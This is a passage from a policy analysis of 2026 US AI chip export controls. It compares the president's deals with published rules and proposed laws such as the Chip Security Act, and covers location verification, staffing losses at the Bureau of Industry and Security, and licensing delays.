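Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, and none of these terms lasted a third of that time. But deals are not the only source of instability, since the AI Diffusion Rule and the affiliates rule were published regulations.

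The argument is much weaker for location checks, which may need only a firmware update. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia. IAPS estimates that it could take as little as six months, which would fit within the period when G42's new chips needed licenses.

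Burga's draft rule allows for this difference. Chips could qualify for easier access by proving their location starting 60 days after publication, or by limiting their own use starting ten months after. Ten months looks optimistic, because Burga also wants the features to resist or reveal tampering, and other researchers expect better-protected chips to take at least two years. Short-lived terms are therefore a serious obstacle to new hardware but a modest one to the location checks that Congress is considering.

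Nvidia designed the H20 to fit BIS's 2023 thresholds, which supports the idea that chipmakers design for rules they expect to last, but BIS restricted the chip anyway. Other exporters have responded to unpredictable controls by avoiding certain controlled products. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of 31 mostly large technology exporters in early 2026, 20% said they were restructuring their business to do this. A company that is dropping a product has no reason to add a security feature to it.

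### Can companies with access bargain requirements away?

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Sen. Elizabeth Warren said Jensen Huang "should be nowhere near the negotiating table", as Roll Call reported. She wanted Congress to legislate AI export policy instead of leaving it to talks that include chief executives. Her argument assumes that a company with access can get rid of a requirement it dislikes.

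There is no public case of officials proposing a chip feature and then dropping it after a company objected in private. Such a case would be the clearest evidence that deal-making can block a mandate. The nearest is the defeat of the GAIN AI Act, but that bill would have given American buyers priority and did not require any chip feature.

Personal access matters in ordinary licensing. When chip companies complain about delays, Kessler tells them to call him to get a license approved, according to people cited in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg article in Transport Topics. Several companies told CSIS they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications. Smaller companies are less able to afford this. If officials and a company also settled technical terms by phone, competitors would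 have no published standard to follow.

But personal control can also make officials stricter. The White House describes the approach of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as "nimble and hands-on" and says the days of rubber-stamping are over. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS granted 16 new licenses for companies on its Entity List of restricted foreign buyers from April through December 2025. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 over four years.

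Companies can also fight a requirement without private access to the president. On September 3, 2026, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. According to Roll Call, they argued that even the appearance of tighter government control over American products would do damage. The legislation Warren prefers is therefore also open to lobbying, but lobbyists have to persuade many more people.

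### Does case-by-case licensing exhaust BIS?

A chip mandate would need people to write a technical standard, judge products against it and investigate failed checks. Officials negotiating individual sales have less time for that work, and BIS's headcount has fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024, according to Transport Topics. The Export Administration, the unit that writes rules and reviews licenses, lost nearly a fifth of its 218 employees. Those who left include the director responsible for semiconductor licensing and at least 15 licensing officers, and an office that worked with allies on export controls is empty.

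BIS was not well prepared for the losses. In 2025, GAO auditors found that the bureau had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). BIS officials told the auditors that an unpredictable budget discouraged forecasts beyond the next annual request.

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren blamed BIS's leaders for a slowdown in licensing, noting that the average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. But BIS reports that the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so most of the increase came before Trump returned to office and made these deals.

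The average can also hide long delays, because it leaves out applications that BIS hasn't yet decided. More than half of the companies in the CSIS survey reported average reviews of over 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. Some applications had been pending for one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). Both surveys drew on companies with an interest in faster licensing, and CSIS warns that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

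CSIS also found a possible link between the delays and the administration's bargaining. Companies that listed China as a main market reported a median review of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, although there were only seven of those. Several said BIS seemed to hold applications for China at the final stage until its leaders gave policy guidance. Officials may have held them because chip access was part of the trade talks, but applications for China also raise harder security questions.

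Staff losses explain the overall slowdown about as well as deal-making does. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 and about 30,500 in 2025, a drop of about 20%, which is close to the fall in its headcount. A person familiar with the agency's operations blamed the slowdown on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications, and denied that tighter control by the agency's leaders had caused a backlog.

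The deals produce little paperwork. BIS expected about 100 applications a year under the H200 policy, a tiny share of its total. But the deals probably take up a larger share of senior officials' attention, which was already stretched. Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, so spending three minutes on each would take him more than five hours a day.

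BIS is getting more money, mostly for enforcement. Its budget rose by 23% for fiscal 2026, and it has requested another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team and add specialized engineers. The new staff could visit data centers and look for missing chips. BIS completed only 1,786 post-shipment checks in fiscal 2025 across every kind of product it controls, so more inspectors would help considerably. But the money does less for the unit that would normally write a chip standard.

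Published rules also create work for BIS. The license requirements that BIS added in November 2026 will bring in more applications, some of which it must review case by case. A rule that automatically accepted chips with approved features would be easier to administer than deals or case-by-case licensing, but BIS would first need to find the staff to write it.

### Technical terms in a license

The main legal argument for deals is that BIS can attach conditions to a license without waiting for Congress. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of BIS's under secretary during Trump's first term, praised the administration for replacing national chip quotas with confidential license requirements in the Gulf, and called those requirements more stringent. Outsiders can't check that claim, because BIS refers only to "strong security conditions" in its annual report.

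Her legal premise is sound, and BIS has used licenses to impose technical limits before. It used to let suppliers ship chipmaking equipment to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories in China without individual licenses. It now requires licenses and uses them to limit the factories' capacity and level of technology. These limits restrict what foreign buyers can do with American equipment long after delivery, as a limit on a chip's use would.

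Monitoring also has precedents. Under its Blue Lantern program, the State Department checks foreign buyers of American weapons before it issues a license, before shipment and after delivery. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials tend to check the sales that look risky, which would raise that share. The program shows that buyers accept inspections as a condition of access, but it relies on people rather than on signals from the product.

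The best technical precedent is a general rule from 2016, in which BIS exempted sensitive technical data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a set standard. The State Department later adopted a similar exemption for military data, and Burga says all the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet BIS's standard. Companies built those services because the standard was public and any of them could benefit from it. A confidential condition in G42's license can't have that effect on other companies.

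### More exports at the same risk

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that verification would help the administration sell more chips. The Center for AI Safety says BIS must otherwise choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese suppliers, and looser ones, which allow more smuggling. The reasoning depends on a simple relationship:

expected number of diverted chips = chips approved × share diverted.

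Suppose officials approve 100,000 chips for a region and expect buyers to divert 5% of them, or 5,000. If location checks cut that share to 2.5%, officials could approve 200,000 chips and still expect to lose 5,000. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has published a measurement of how location checks affect smuggling.

Burga turned this idea into a specific incentive. The AI Diffusion Rule let a company in most countries buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year, worth around $42.5 million, without a license. Smugglers could have exploited this allowance by setting up shell companies in a few hours for a few thousand dollars each. Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 chips in countries where he saw a high risk of diversion, unless the chips had certified security features. Chipmakers would have had to prove that the features worked, which would have spared BIS much of the testing.

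Under his plan, chipmakers benefit from adding a feature only if chips without it face tighter export limits. Deals can undermine that incentive, because if a president grants the same access in return for investment, the chipmaker can leave the feature out.

If officials saw verification as a way to approve more sales, they would probably have offered larger quantities to buyers who accepted it, but there is no clear public example of this. When BIS exempted approved Emirati buyers from licensing in July 2026, it did not ask for location checks in return.

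### Will buyers accept the conditions?

The Commerce Department said in March 2026 that any new chip rule would follow the model of its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and that officials were discussing "formalizing that approach". On this view, buyers who badly want American chips will accept demanding terms, which can later become general policy. G42's plan to track its own chips supports the claim that buyers will accept such terms. According to the document Alper and Nellis saw, the administration had also required assurances from the Saudi government.

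China is the main counterexample. Reuters suggested in March that the security requirements for the H200 might lead China not to buy it. Beijing had other reasons to limit purchases, so its response doesn't show that the conditions alone deter buyers. Buyers' willingness to accept such conditions probably depends on how easily they can do without American chips. Abu Dhabi has built its AI plans around them, while Beijing is trying to replace them.

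Buyers' acceptance of monitoring in a deal may also not predict how they would react to a law. G42 had reason to accept monitoring because it hoped to get chips that others could not. If every foreign buyer had to accept the same checks, none would gain an advantage by agreeing. The trade groups argue that a legal requirement would reinforce a perception that American products can't be trusted.

### Do contested deals push Congress to act?

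Deals might also help a mandate by provoking opposition. In September 2026, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls" to China, and Senate Democrats used Xi's visit to demand votes on the chip bills. If anger about the deals drives legislation, bills should advance after a controversial sale and restrict what the president just allowed.

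The AI Overwatch Act fits that prediction well. A House committee passed it the month after Trump announced the H200 sales, and the bill would take the decision on Blackwell chips away from him for 18 months.

The Chip Security Act is harder to explain as a reaction to Trump's deals, because Sen. Tom Cotton introduced it two months before the administration allowed H20 sales again. The House committee voted on it a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro smuggling case. Concern about smuggling could have led to this bill without any deals. The H200 sales may still have helped the bill indirectly, since Senate negotiators put it in the same package as the more confrontational AI Overwatch Act.

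The scandal over Huang makes the effect of the deals even harder to isolate. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) described the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal, and Sen. Tim Scott endorsed the chip bills on the day Huang testified. Deal-making can also discourage legislation, because members of the president's party may not want to weaken him in a negotiation. The White House helped defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025, when Trump was about to approve the H200 sales.

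### General rules can lack chip features too

The Biden administration preferred published rules and did not ask chipmakers for a share of their revenue, but it also did not require location checks. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said in March 2024 that there was "no technological silver bullet". BIS would not try to require location monitoring until someone showed it was workable, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024). Ten months later, BIS suggested ping times as one way for data center operators to verify their chips' location under the AI Diffusion Rule.

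Burga gives several reasons for this caution that are unrelated to deals. BIS finds it hard to specify features that don't exist yet, lacks the expertise to test them and may fear that buyers will get around them. It was already short of staff. He opposes a blanket mandate for most features because it could force chipmakers to adopt mechanisms that aren't ready, but he considers a mandate reasonable for location checks that use functions already in the chips.

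Dorsey, writing for the Heritage Foundation, puts more weight on a common requirement. Nvidia already offered customers an optional location service in May 2026, but Dorsey argued that a mandatory, standardized requirement to use one was missing. Nvidia has since made its software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, but other chipmakers don't have to do the same.

The March 2026 draft rule complicates the comparison between deals and general rules. Commerce said its new rules would follow the Gulf agreements, and the draft would have required exporter monitoring and anti-clustering software for small license-free orders. None of the general chip export rules BIS has published in Trump's second term requires either.
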